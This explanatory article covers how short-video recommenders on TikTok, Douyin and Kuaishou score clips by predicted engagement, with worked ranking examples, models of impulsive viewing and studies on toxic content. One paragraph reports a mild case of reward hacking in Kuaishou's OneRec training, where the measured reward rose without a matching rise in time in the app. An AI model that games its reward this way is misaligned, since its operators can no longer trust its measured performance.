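# Engagement optimisation on short-video platforms and the promotion of extreme content

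## What is a short-video feed, and how does it pick the next video?

A short-video feed is a stream of clips, most of them under a few minutes long, that an app plays one at a time, full-screen on a phone. The viewer swipes up to start the next clip. TikTok made the format popular worldwide. Its parent company, ByteDance, runs a separate app in China called Douyin, which competes there with Kuaishou. YouTube Shorts and Meta's Reels (on Instagram and Facebook) follow the same design. Each feed uses a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large stock, using predictions learned from past behaviour. Engineers train it mainly to predict engagement, which means measurable behaviour towards a video, such as watching, finishing, liking, commenting, sharing or following. Regulators, researchers and the companies disagree about whether, and how strongly,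 a system trained this way steers people towards hateful, violent or self-destructive material.

Short-video platforms have very large audiences, but the published counts measure different things. Facebook and Instagram each have 3 billion monthly users by Meta's count, according to Social Media Today's *Meta still has widest social media reach* (2026), but that includes people who never watch a Reel. YouTube's chief executive put Shorts at an average of 200 billion views a day in his annual letter (YouTube, 2026). TikTok's worldwide figure of 1 billion monthly users dates from 2021. Its advertising tools now report a reach of 2.33 billion, compared with 2.77 billion for all of YouTube, according to DataReportal's *Global social media statistics* (2026), but advertising reach can count a person with two accounts twice. The regional figures are more reliable. *TikTok continues to add users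 in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports 189 million monthly users in the European Union, from a disclosure required by EU law, and 200 million in the United States. In China, the market researcher QuestMobile counted more than 1 billion monthly users for Douyin, according to *QuestMobile：抖音APP月活跃用户规模超10亿，领跑短视频行业* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Kuaishou averaged 819 million monthly and 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (第一财经, 2026).

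The typical TikTok user spends 1 hour and 37 minutes a day in the Android app, according to app-tracking data in *Digital 2026*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. If clips average 20 seconds, that is about 290 clips a day.

### What the viewer chooses

A clip starts playing as soon as the user opens the app. The user doesn't choose from a list of titles, and the feed has no end. The European Commission (2026), in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, objected to features including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system".

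A short-video feed can choose videos without the user searching for anything or following any accounts. On a search page, the user types what they want and the software looks for a match. In a feed of followed accounts, the user picks the sources, though software may change the order of the posts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that people joining other social networks begin by choosing friends or accounts to follow, whereas TikTok's feed begins with inferences from implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a particular video. Users therefore have less explicit control over what they see.

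Viewers do control when they swipe, and the full-screen format makes the swipe unusually informative. TikTok shows one clip at a time, so the platform can link each second of watching, or an early exit, to that clip. On a page that lists ten posts, it is harder to tell which one held a reader's attention for thirty seconds. A TikTok viewer who never presses a button still produces a usable signal every few seconds, about 290 times a day on the estimate above.

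TikTok users can also shape their feed deliberately with a "Not interested" button, filters for keywords and hashtags, and a refresh that clears the feed. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that EU investigators reached preliminary conclusions that a refresh helps only briefly and that "Not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok may still challenge these conclusions.

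### One clip's way through the system

Suppose someone uploads a clip titled "what I eat in a day" to TikTok. TikTok describes the stages the clip passes through in *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, and they are broadly the same on the other large platforms.

The first stage is a safety check, in which automated classifiers and human moderators compare the upload with the platform's rules. TikTok removes a clip that breaks the rules. It leaves up a clip that it considers unsuitable for a broad audience, but bars it from the For You feed, the app's main screen. All other clips enter the pool of videos that the system may recommend, except those from account holders under 16, which are excluded whatever they show. A video about an ordinary day's meals breaks no rule, so it enters the pool.

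When a viewer opens the app, the system has to fill the screen almost instantly. Kuaishou's recommender chooses from roughly a billion videos and handles more than 400,000 requests a second, with less than half a second for each, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025). No detailed model could examine a billion videos in that time, so the system works in stages. The first, called retrieval, is a fast, crude step that selects a manageable set of candidates. It works partly by comparing users. If another user engaged with two videos that this viewer also engaged with, a third video from that user's history becomes a candidate. Our clip might enter the set because people with similar histories watched it or, if it is too new to have a history, because of its hashtags, soundtrack, length and language.

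The system then scores each candidate video, using models to estimate the probability of several different reactions. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, finishing, skipping, following the author, tapping the soundtrack, marking the video "Not interested" and watching for a certain length of time. The system combines these estimates into a single ranking score and sorts the candidates by it. Meta describes much the same procedure for Facebook, but it also asks some users in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts the answers for other posts.

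Many platforms use a lighter scoring model to narrow the candidates before running the heavier one. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking, in which each stage passes its top few items to the next. Later stages can only choose from what earlier ones keep, so if the crude first step drops a clip, the more accurate final model never scores it.

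A re-ranking step then checks the sorted list for neighbouring videos that are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound, and replaces some of them. Other rules apply at various points in the process; one of TikTok's ensures that the feed includes creators from the viewer's own region.

If the viewer watches the video to the end and then swipes on, the app logs this and immediately updates the viewer's profile, so that similar clips score higher in the next batch. The log also becomes training data for the models, which changes their predictions for everybody else. However, it contains reactions only to videos that the system chose to show, not how the same person would have reacted to the other candidates.

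### Newer systems that merge the stages

In 2025 Kuaishou began using OneRec, a recommender that replaces most of this cascade with one model. It borrows its design from the language models behind chatbots, which generate a sentence by predicting one word-piece after another. OneRec predicts one video code after another, and the app looks up the existing videos those codes refer to.

To create the codes, a model compresses each video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into a numerical summary. Training makes the summaries more alike for videos that the same people tend to watch. A clustering procedure then turns each summary into a three-part code, running from coarse to fine, so that similar videos share the beginning of their codes. Because the vocabulary of code parts is fixed, the system can handle a stock of videos that grows every day and apply what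 it has learned about old videos to new ones.

An encoder takes in basic facts about the viewer, such as age and gender, along with the last 20 videos they watched, up to 256 that drew a strong positive response, and a compressed record of a lifetime's viewing that can run to 100,000 videos. A decoder uses this to generate the codes for the next videos, guided by a separate reward model that scores the results. The version Deng and colleagues describe generates a whole session of 5 to 10 videos, so the model learns how videos follow one another without hand-written rules for variety. It trains on past sessions judged good by criteria that include at least five videos actually watched, total viewing time above a threshold, and likes, saves or shares.

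When the *OneRec Technical Report* was published, the system was handling about a quarter of all requests on Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version. Time spent in the two apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively, and running costs were 10.6% of those of the older pipeline. Savings that large give other platforms good reason to try the same approach. In the third quarter of 2026, Kuaishou was also using a generative re-ranking model called GoalRank for short videos, which increased viewing time without needing extra computing power for serving, according to 第一财经. OneRec merges retrieval and ranking, so a separate safety check at upload can be used with either OneRec or the older pipeline.

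### What counts as extreme

"Extreme content" here means hateful, violent, self-harm, conspiracist or strongly hostile material. It falls into three classes that raise quite different problems.

Some extreme content is illegal, though the law varies by country. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. Other extreme content is legal but breaks a platform's rules. TikTok, for instance, removes videos under its policies on suicide and self-harm and on dangerous challenges. Either the law or the platform's own rules require both kinds to be taken down, so if such a clip appears in a feed, moderation has failed.

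Borderline content is harder to define. It is legal and within the rules, or nearly so, but many people consider it harmful. Examples include a video that hints at a conspiracy without asserting it and one that expresses contempt for a group without using slurs. No statute or rulebook lists such content, so each research team has to write its own definition, and two teams can report different amounts of it in the same feed. TikTok lets some videos stay up but keeps them out of the For You feed. This category includes some borderline content, while the rest competes for attention on the same terms as other videos.

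Some harm also comes from seeing many similar videos rather than from any single one. A "what I eat in a day" video is harmless to nearly everyone, but several hundred of them may harm a teenager with an eating disorder. In November 2026 the European Commission argued, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, that endless exposure to content about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health. Martin reported that its officials deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, and cited "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend built around thinness. TikTok calls this problem "Concentrated Content" and runs what it calls dispersion models to break up series of similar videos.

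The usual measure of safety also misses this kind of harm. Platforms tend to report how many rule-breaking videos they removed. Isola (2026) observes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that removals don't show whether a user is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same theme. Checking that requires looking at the sequence of videos each person is shown, which outsiders can rarely do.

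### Rabbit holes and amplification

Two words dominate the argument about these feeds, and people use both of them loosely.

A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that grows narrower, and sometimes more extreme, as the user keeps watching. A feed narrows when a viewer who lingers on sad videos gets more of them. It escalates when the videos become more extreme, moving from dieting tips to starvation, or from complaints about immigration to calls for violence. A feed can narrow without escalating. Narrowing is easy to understand from the pipeline described above, since each completed view raises the scores of similar clips, but escalation needs some further cause. The Commission's announcement alleges repetition and contains no finding that TikTok leads people step by step towards more radical material.

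Amplification means showing a kind of content more often than a comparison feed would. The simplest measure is the content's share of the recommended feed divided by its share of the comparison feed. A ratio above 1 means the content is amplified, and a ratio below 1 means it is shown less often than in the comparison feed. The claim that an algorithm amplifies something has no definite meaning without a comparison feed, and the choice of that feed can determine whether the claim holds.

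Whether a recommender amplifies hostile political videos depends on what its feed is compared with. Suppose these videos make up 2% of a woman's For You feed. If she follows a lot of angry commentators, hostile videos might make up 4% of a chronological feed of the accounts she follows, and by that comparison the recommender halves her exposure. They might also make up 2% of a feed of the most popular videos in her country, in which case the recommender leaves her exposure unchanged. They might make up only 0.5% of a random draw from all eligible uploads, and by that comparison the recommender quadruples her exposure.

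Each of these comparisons suits a different question, and each has a flaw. Comparison with a chronological feed shows what ranking adds to the user's own choice of accounts, but a chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly and is nearly empty for the many TikTok users who follow hardly anyone. A popularity-based feed is the same for everybody, so it helps to isolate the effect of personalisation, but videos become popular largely because the recommender showed them. A random draw reflects the full stock of videos, but hardly anyone would choose to watch most of them, so almost any selection that people enjoy will look like amplification of something.

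The ratio also doesn't show how often a viewer sees such clips. If a certain sort of violent clip makes up one in 10,000 random uploads and four in 10,000 recommended ones, the recommender has quadrupled its share, but someone who watches 290 recommended clips a day would see one about every nine days.

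## What does the ranking system maximise, and can it tell good from bad?

TikTok, Kuaishou and their rivals rank candidate videos by a score, so what a feed favours depends on which predictions go into the score and how much weight each one gets. The companies keep most of this secret. Outsiders know about it mainly from a TikTok document that leaked in 2021, a website that Douyin launched in 2025 and technical papers by Kuaishou's engineers.

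### The formula in TikTok's internal document

In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the recommender to nontechnical colleagues, and a company spokeswoman confirmed that it was genuine, according to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. The employee who passed it to the newspaper found the app's tendency to push "sad" content disturbing, as the technology site Gizmodo reported. The document gives this equation for scoring a video:

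Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

The Times did not define the terms, but *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an interpretation that fits. Each P is the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take some action, such as liking the video, commenting on it or playing it at all. E is the estimated time the viewer will spend playing it. Each V is the value the company places on that behaviour. The total is therefore the expected value to the company of showing the video to that viewer, and the system returns the videos with the highest totals. Since videos in the feed start automatically, "play" presumably means staying past some short minimum.

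The equation uses predictions about each viewer, so the same clip can score high for a teenager and low for her father. Some coverage instead treated it as a tally of reactions, which would put the videos in the same order for everybody. *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) quotes the newsletter Protocol, which wrote that the system scores each video by its number of likes and comments and its playtime.

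TikTok's engineers warned their colleagues that the equation was "highly simplified", but said the real one follows the same logic. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document, called the approach "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed the company's advantage to huge volumes of data and an audience willing to watch whatever the software recommends (FlowingData, *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data*, 2021). The engineers had also considered how the basic equation could go wrong. They worried that repetition would bore people, and they penalised videos that asked for likes.

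The document lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". It describes the company's "ultimate goal" more bluntly as adding daily active users. To that end, Smith wrote, TikTok optimised for retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent. Likes and comments were presumably included in the sum because they help to predict or increase both.

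All of this is now five years old, and the list of predicted reactions that TikTok publishes today is longer.

### Two clips and a set of weights

To see how such a sum behaves, take some invented numbers. Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, a play 1 and each second of watching 0.1. The system can show one viewer either a tutorial on fixing a tap or a clip of a man insulting a shop assistant. The clip will probably enrage the viewer.

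| Behaviour | Weight | Tutorial: prediction | Tutorial: points | Enraging clip: prediction | Enraging clip: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Comment | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Watching | 0.1 per second | 12 seconds | 1.2 | 20 seconds | 2.0 |
| Play | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ranking score | | | 2.7 | | 4.1 |

The enraging clip scores much higher. The viewer is half as likely to like it, but she is five times as likely to comment and will probably stay eight seconds longer. The sum doesn't include what either clip contains, so a moving rescue story with the same predictions as the second clip would also score 4.1. Tone doesn't affect the comment term either, since "this is disgusting" and "thank you, that fixed my tap" each count as one comment.

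The order depends on the weights as well as the predictions, so it can change even when the original predictions about the viewer stay the same. If the company gave comments a weight of zero, the enraging clip would still win, by 3.1 to 2.5. If it also raised the weight of a like to 50, the tutorial would win by 4.1 to 3.9. A negative weight could also put the tutorial first. Suppose the company keeps the original weights but subtracts 60 points for a dislike, and the viewer has a 3% chance of disliking the enraging clip and a 0.5% chance of disliking the tutorial. The tutorial then wins by 2.4 to 2.3.

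### What companies have disclosed since

Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, announced the company's explanatory website in March 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). China's internet regulator had begun a campaign against the misuse of algorithms some months earlier, so Douyin had reason to present its system as understandable and under control. Its formula closely resembles the one in the TikTok document. It multiplies the predicted probability of an action by a value weight, according to BestHub's English summary, *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*. The actions include likes, follows, shares, dislikes, taps on the author's picture and time spent reading comments. Douyin also weighs creators' earnings and the health of its "ecosystem". It says it uses the weights partly because probabilities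 alone would put good medium-length videos at a disadvantage, since fewer people finish them.

In the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou's engineers write that weighted sums are hard to tune by hand and take little account of differences between users. The app has hundreds of competing goals, set by the interests of viewers, creators and the company. For OneRec, the engineers replaced the hand-made sum with a learned preference score called the P-Score.

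The P-Score comes from a neural network with several branches, each of which learns to predict one behaviour. A final stage combines what the branches have computed with information about the user and the video, and outputs a single number, p, between 0 and 1. During training, the engineers compare p with what the viewer really did. For each behaviour, the label y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the weight they give that behaviour. The network learns by reducing this quantity, known as its loss:

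loss = sum over behaviours of w × −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The labels include clicking, viewing, viewing for a long time and liking. If a behaviour happened, the loss is small when p is close to 1 and grows steeply as p approaches 0. If it didn't happen, the reverse holds. The same p is used for all the behaviours, so a network that minimised the expected loss perfectly would output the weighted average of their probabilities. This follows from setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero. For example, if the only behaviours were a long view with probability 0.5 and weight 2 and a like with probability 0.05 and weight 1, p would be (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.05) ÷ 3, or 0.35.

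So the learned score closely resembles the 2021 sum. The network now combines the predictions for each user, but people still choose which behaviours count and adjust the weights.

OneRec then uses the P-Score as a reward. For a sample of users, the model generates a batch of candidate videos and the reward network scores each one. Training then makes the model more likely to generate candidates that score above the batch's average and less likely to generate those that score below it. Because the comparison is relative, a video only has to attract more of the chosen behaviours than the alternatives, not meet a fixed standard.

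Kuaishou's engineers acknowledge that they have no definition of a good recommendation. In one set of experiments, they simplified the problem by rewarding only the predicted probability that the user would view the video. In one configuration, watch time rose by 5.22% and time in the app by 1.49% compared with the older pipeline, but people viewed 15.06% fewer videos. Most of that drop was already present before the reward-based training. Fewer videos watched for longer could mean that people had found something absorbing, or that the feed had lost its variety. The engineers took the drop as a warning that better viewing figures don't necessarily mean better recommendations. When they used the P-Score instead, time in the app, watch time and the number of videos viewed all rose slightly compared with OneRec without it.

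The engineers also found a mild case of reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without a matching rise in what the reward stands for. One change to the training method raised the predicted viewing score by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%, which the engineers attributed to a poorly defined reward. The reward was a proxy for time in the app, which is itself a proxy for whether people benefit from the videos. The experiment did not measure that benefit, so it could not show whether more time in the app made people better off.

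The second version of the system bases its reward on users' real reactions and adjusts watch time for video length, since a long video collects more seconds than a short one even if people like it less. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this as making the signal reflect "content quality" rather than duration. Quality here means how well a video holds attention for its length, so an enraging clip can rate highly.

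Kuaishou judges a new model by testing it on a share of its real users. It tested OneRec on 5% of traffic for a week, looking mainly at App Stay Time, the total time spent in the app, and seven-day lifetime (LT7), a measure of user retention over a week. LT7 rose by 0.05% in the main app and 0.08% in the Lite version, and stay time also rose. The company treats an improvement of 0.01% in LT7 or 0.1% in stay time as statistically significant; 0.1% of an hour is less than four seconds. It also reported watch time, videos viewed, likes, follows, comments, saves and forwards. Several of these measures can rise even when viewers regret the time they spent.

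The priorities have not changed in newer work. *PROMISE* (2026), a Kuaishou paper from January, describes a trial in the company's main app and its Lite version, with about 20 million users of each in the test group. Total usage time rose by 0.121% in the main app and 0.131% in the Lite version. *PIT* (2026), from February, names stay time and LT7 as the primary indicators. These correspond closely to time spent and retention, the two aims Smith found in TikTok's document. Kuaishou is a different company, so its papers can't establish what TikTok maximises now.

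### "Just an ID"

Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC in March 2026 that engineers paid little attention to what posts contained: "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." In the BBC's article, which MyJoyOnline republished, he compared the company to a car factory. His team built the engine and expected the content safety teams to build good brakes, by removing harmful posts before the algorithm could promote them.

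Han gave a similar account of Douyin, according to the Chinese site Ganhuoku. He said that machine and human review filters out bad material at several stages because the recommender does not understand content. As a video gets more views, Douyin reviews it more often and applies a stricter standard.

Under this division of labour, neither team has the job of asking whether a hostile but permitted video should be promoted. Safety teams enforce rules that borderline content mostly doesn't break, and the engine treats a video that passes review like any other. Ding said that as his colleagues made almost weekly improvements to the algorithm, he began to see more borderline posts, which appeared only after users had been browsing for a while. This is one engineer's impression, without counts or a comparison feed. TikTok dismissed the whistleblowers' accounts as "fabricated claims" and said it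 invests in technology that keeps harmful content from ever being viewed.

Ding was describing what the engineers looked at, but the software itself can have information about content. Kuaishou's video codes reflect what is shown and said in each clip, so OneRec can distinguish a baking video from a street fight before it has data on who watches them.

But a network can represent content without judging whether it is good or bad. Suppose it has learned an internal feature that responds to videos expressing contempt for migrants. Training adjusts the effect of that feature according to what viewers did. If people with a certain history tended to watch such videos, the feature raises the score for similar people, and if they swiped away, it lowers the score. The network may detect contempt very accurately, yet nothing in the training signal marks contempt as bad. Douyin's website similarly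 describes the algorithm as establishing "correlations between user behaviour and content features, rather than understanding the content itself" (translated by Feng in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*). In one of Douyin's examples, the system can estimate how long people will watch a sunset video and whether they will share it without understanding why it appeals to them. Douyin concedes that optimising without such understanding can spread inappropriate material if left unconstrained.

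Ding also called the algorithm a "black box" and said that engineers have no control over the deep-learning system itself. He is right that nobody can easily trace why a large network gave one clip a slightly higher score than another. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* disputes the idea that these systems are too complicated to understand, noting that a lot is known about how they work. But engineers do decide what the network learns to predict and how to use its predictions.

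### Is the optimiser neutral?

People choose the ranking system's target and the weights in its scoring sum, so the feed is not neutral. The training procedure is neutral in the sense that it optimises for whatever target engineers set, and it would promote cookery lessons as readily as insults if cookery lessons scored higher. The scoring sum is even-handed in a narrow way, because it applies the same weights to left-wing and right-wing videos, and to tutorials and rants.

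Kuaishou's OneRec beat the older system on several business measures, but without extra filtering it also showed considerably more videos from content farms, which are accounts that mass-produce clipped and recycled videos of uneven quality. The engineers therefore set a desired maximum share for these videos. When the share exceeds that limit, they multiply the reward for such videos by a factor between 0 and 1. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady.

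Many recycled clips did well on the behavioural measures the network was trained on. People at Kuaishou, not the network, decided that the clips harmed the platform, identified which videos counted as recycled, and chose the limit and the penalty. They could apply the same multiplication to videos that express contempt or glamorise self-harm, if they were willing to and could label such videos reliably.

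Choosing weights also involves a value judgment, although it looks more like ordinary engineering. Viewing data cannot establish that a comment is worth two likes unless someone first specifies what comments and likes are supposed to achieve. A company can run experiments to find which weights produce the most time in the app. Those weights then rest on evidence, but the decision to increase time in the app is still a value judgment. Eligibility rules, such as TikTok's exclusion of videos from account holders under 16, involve judgments too.

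People also decide how much engagement to give up for safety. TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement, according to a sealed document reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). The group included a teenager who died, though this alone does not show that the missing change contributed to the death. Companies routinely keep a comparison group when they test a feature, and they need one to tell whether a safety measure works, but the reported purpose of this one was to measure engagement.

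### Does watching show what people want?

A serious defence of the platforms' chosen target is that people's behaviour is the best available evidence of what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences. Viewers may say in a survey that they'd like more documentaries because the answer flatters them, whereas watching a video takes time they could have used for something else. Ranking by some other idea of what is good for viewers would let a company or an official decide that for them. A recommender can also find interests that people couldn't have named in advance. Smith, quoted by the blogger Althouse (2021), called TikTok "astonishingly good at revealing people's desires even to themselves".

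Douyin applies this argument to fame. On its website, it denies pushing chosen creators to stardom and compares their rise to a mass audition in which users pick the winners. It says the algorithm only predicts likes and shares, while the content makes people react. This leaves out an important step, because the predictions decide which creators users see.

A more general problem with inferring preferences from a feed is that viewers don't choose from a set of visible options. When someone picks a film from a list, her choice is evidence of how she ranks it against the others. On a short-video feed, she can only keep watching the current clip or skip to an unknown one. Watching for 20 seconds shows that the clip held her attention for that long, but not that she would have chosen it over a tutorial she never saw.

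Even when people choose freely, they may not choose what they would judge best on reflection. For example, they stare at car crashes and finish arguments they wish they hadn't started. Smith's article acknowledges this by citing the playwright David Mamet's remark that audiences return to summer films "because they are not satisfying", which gives them a chance to repeat the compulsion. According to an internal Facebook study that the BBC obtained, outrage draws so many reactions that, when ranking by engagement, "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it."

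What people say on reflection should not necessarily override what they do. A man who says in a survey that he watches too much football may be expressing guilt rather than a settled wish to watch less, and he might be worse off if he did. Researchers have built formal models of viewers whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences, and platforms such as Meta use surveys to gather some evidence of those preferences. A ranking system trained only on behaviour has no such evidence, so its designers have in effect chosen to favour impulses whenever the two conflict.

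How much that matters depends on which videos the conflict affects. If people watched every kind of video somewhat longer than they would choose to on reflection, by the same proportion, correcting for it might leave the ranking much the same. The order changes when the gap is larger for some kinds of content than for others. Suppose the viewer in the worked example would, on reflection, want to spend the full 12 seconds on the tutorial but only two of the 20 on the enraging clip. If the system counted only the seconds she would endorse and kept every weight unchanged, the tutorial would outscore the clip by 2.7 to 2.3.

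## Why would maximising watch time favour extreme content?

The enraging clip in the worked example beat the tutorial because the invented numbers gave it more comments and eight more seconds of watching. A real feed favours extreme material only if hostile, shocking or self-destructive clips have a similar advantage. There are several reasons to expect one, some supported by experiments with real users and others so far only by mathematics or simulation.

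### Hostile material holds attention

People tend to react more strongly to bad events than to good ones. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding from social psychology as a reason why ranking by engagement might promote toxic posts. Viewers need not approve of what they see, because the system counts their watch time whether they do or not.

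In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a press call that people engage more with content as it gets closer to what the company's rules prohibit, and that this seems to be true wherever the company draws the line (transcript in Facebook, 2018). In a note published the same day, which Facebook (2020) later forwarded to Dutch officials, he added that this happens "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". His examples included sexually suggestive photos and offensive posts that fell just short of the company's definition of hate speech.

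If Zuckerberg is right, stricter rules won't remove the incentive, because the most engaging permitted posts will be the ones that come closest to breaking the new rules. He proposed demotion instead, lowering a post's ranking score so that fewer people see it. He had access to the company's data, but he didn't report how large the effects were, and he was describing Facebook before it had Reels.

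The measured advantage on TikTok is small. For *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) collected 51,680 political videos posted by 15,344 accounts between January and November 2024. They started with accounts that used election hashtags and found others through the videos those accounts had liked. Software transcribed the speech, and a classifier scored it for toxicity, a much broader category than extreme content that covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion.

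Toxic videos drew 2.3% more interactions (likes, comments and shares combined) than non-toxic ones, after adjustment for topic, political leaning, views, author, soundtrack and posting day. Videos with a stronger red tint drew 0.7% more. Before adjustment, partisan videos had about 2.2 times the median views and interactions of non-partisan ones. After adjustment, non-partisan videos drew only 4% fewer interactions than Democratic-leaning ones, so most of the raw gap seems to reflect who posted the videos and how many people saw them.

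These figures don't show how TikTok's ranking treats toxic videos. Biswas and colleagues counted interactions, not watch time. They also held views constant, so the 2.3% leaves out any extra views that the recommender gave to toxic videos. Toxic videos may also have differed from the others in ways that the adjustments missed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested cause and effect by hiding toxic posts from some users. In the summer of 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a desktop browser extension. After two weeks of recording, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen participants. It hid any post, comment or reply that a classifier scored above 0.3, which roughly means that three in ten human raters would call it toxic. (One of the researchers, writing later for ProMarket, gives the threshold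 as 0.2.) The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms served.

Over the next six weeks, hiding toxic text cut time on Facebook by 9.2% (1.3 minutes a day) and on YouTube by 6.8% (0.6 minutes a day). Time on Twitter didn't change significantly. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so they seem to have looked elsewhere for some of what they had lost.

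The extension hid only 4.9% of the content on Facebook, but time spent there fell by nearly twice that percentage. However, the comparison group had nothing hidden, so part of the fall could have come from disrupting a carefully optimised feed rather than from removing toxic posts. In response, the researchers rely partly on a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing and took up their time.

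Together, the two experiments are good evidence that hostility attracts engagement. They are weaker evidence about short videos, because the extension hid only text. On YouTube, it hid comments but not videos.

### When impulse and considered preference conflict

Watch time is an unreliable guide to what people want because they don't always stop watching when they have had enough. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, without knowing whether the guest loved the crisps or had been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

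Their model divides a viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. It has four quantities:

- v is the average benefit the viewer gets from a video while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she would still benefit from another.
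- p is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes straight on to the next one without deciding to.

A visit has two phases. In the first, she gains v − W from each video, for an average of 1/(1 − q) videos. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to hook her. She watches an average of p/(1 − p) more videos, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. This leads to two formulas:

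expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to stop watching, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Expected videos watched | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
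| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tracks only the middle column sees steady improvement and then a sudden loss. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this pattern resembles a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account. The platform also can't tell from the length of a visit whether a feed is good or bad. If nothing hooked her but her interest lasted longer, with q at about 0.93, she would also watch 14 videos, but her benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

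More compelling videos can also be better for the viewer. Suppose that v rises in step with p from the same starting point. Her benefit then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when p is 0.68. Her watch time keeps increasing until p reaches about 0.93, where her benefit has fallen to zero. Over much of that range, a platform that maximises engagement is doing what she would want, but it has no way of telling where her benefit peaks.

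The model assumes that people accurately judge what a visit will be like. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay would keep coming back to sessions that leave her worse off. The model is also not specific to extreme content, and cake-decorating videos could have a high p. It predicts an advantage for extreme clips only if they are harder to stop watching than other clips. Zuckerberg's remark about posts that people engage with and say they dislike suggests that some borderline content fits that description.

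### Selecting hard on an imperfect measure

Even a fairly good measure can give bad results when a system uses it to pick a few items from a very large pool. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

Suppose a video's engagement is the sum of its value to the viewer and its arousal, meaning how strongly it excites her, whether through anger, fear or delight. Across all the videos, value and arousal are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Value has a standard deviation of 1 and arousal has a standard deviation of 2. The system shows her the video with the highest engagement out of 1,000.

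Engagement has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen video's expected engagement is about 7.2. Value contributes one-fifth of the variance in engagement and arousal four-fifths. With normal distributions, the chosen video's expected engagement divides in the same proportions, into about 1.4 of value and 5.8 of arousal. If the system had chosen by value alone, the video's expected value would have been about 3.2, with average arousal.

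Only about two videos in the 1,000 are as arousing as this typical winner, while around 70 are more valuable. Choosing by engagement is still much better than choosing at random, which has an expected value of zero. It gives the viewer 45% of the benefit that a perfect measure would.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The winner's expected value drops to zero if arousing videos tend to be less valuable, with a correlation of −0.5, and rises to about 2.5 if the correlation is +0.5. If arousal varies half as much as value instead of twice as much, the expected value is about 2.9 and the problem almost disappears. Engagement data can't show which case applies, because they record only the sum of value and arousal.

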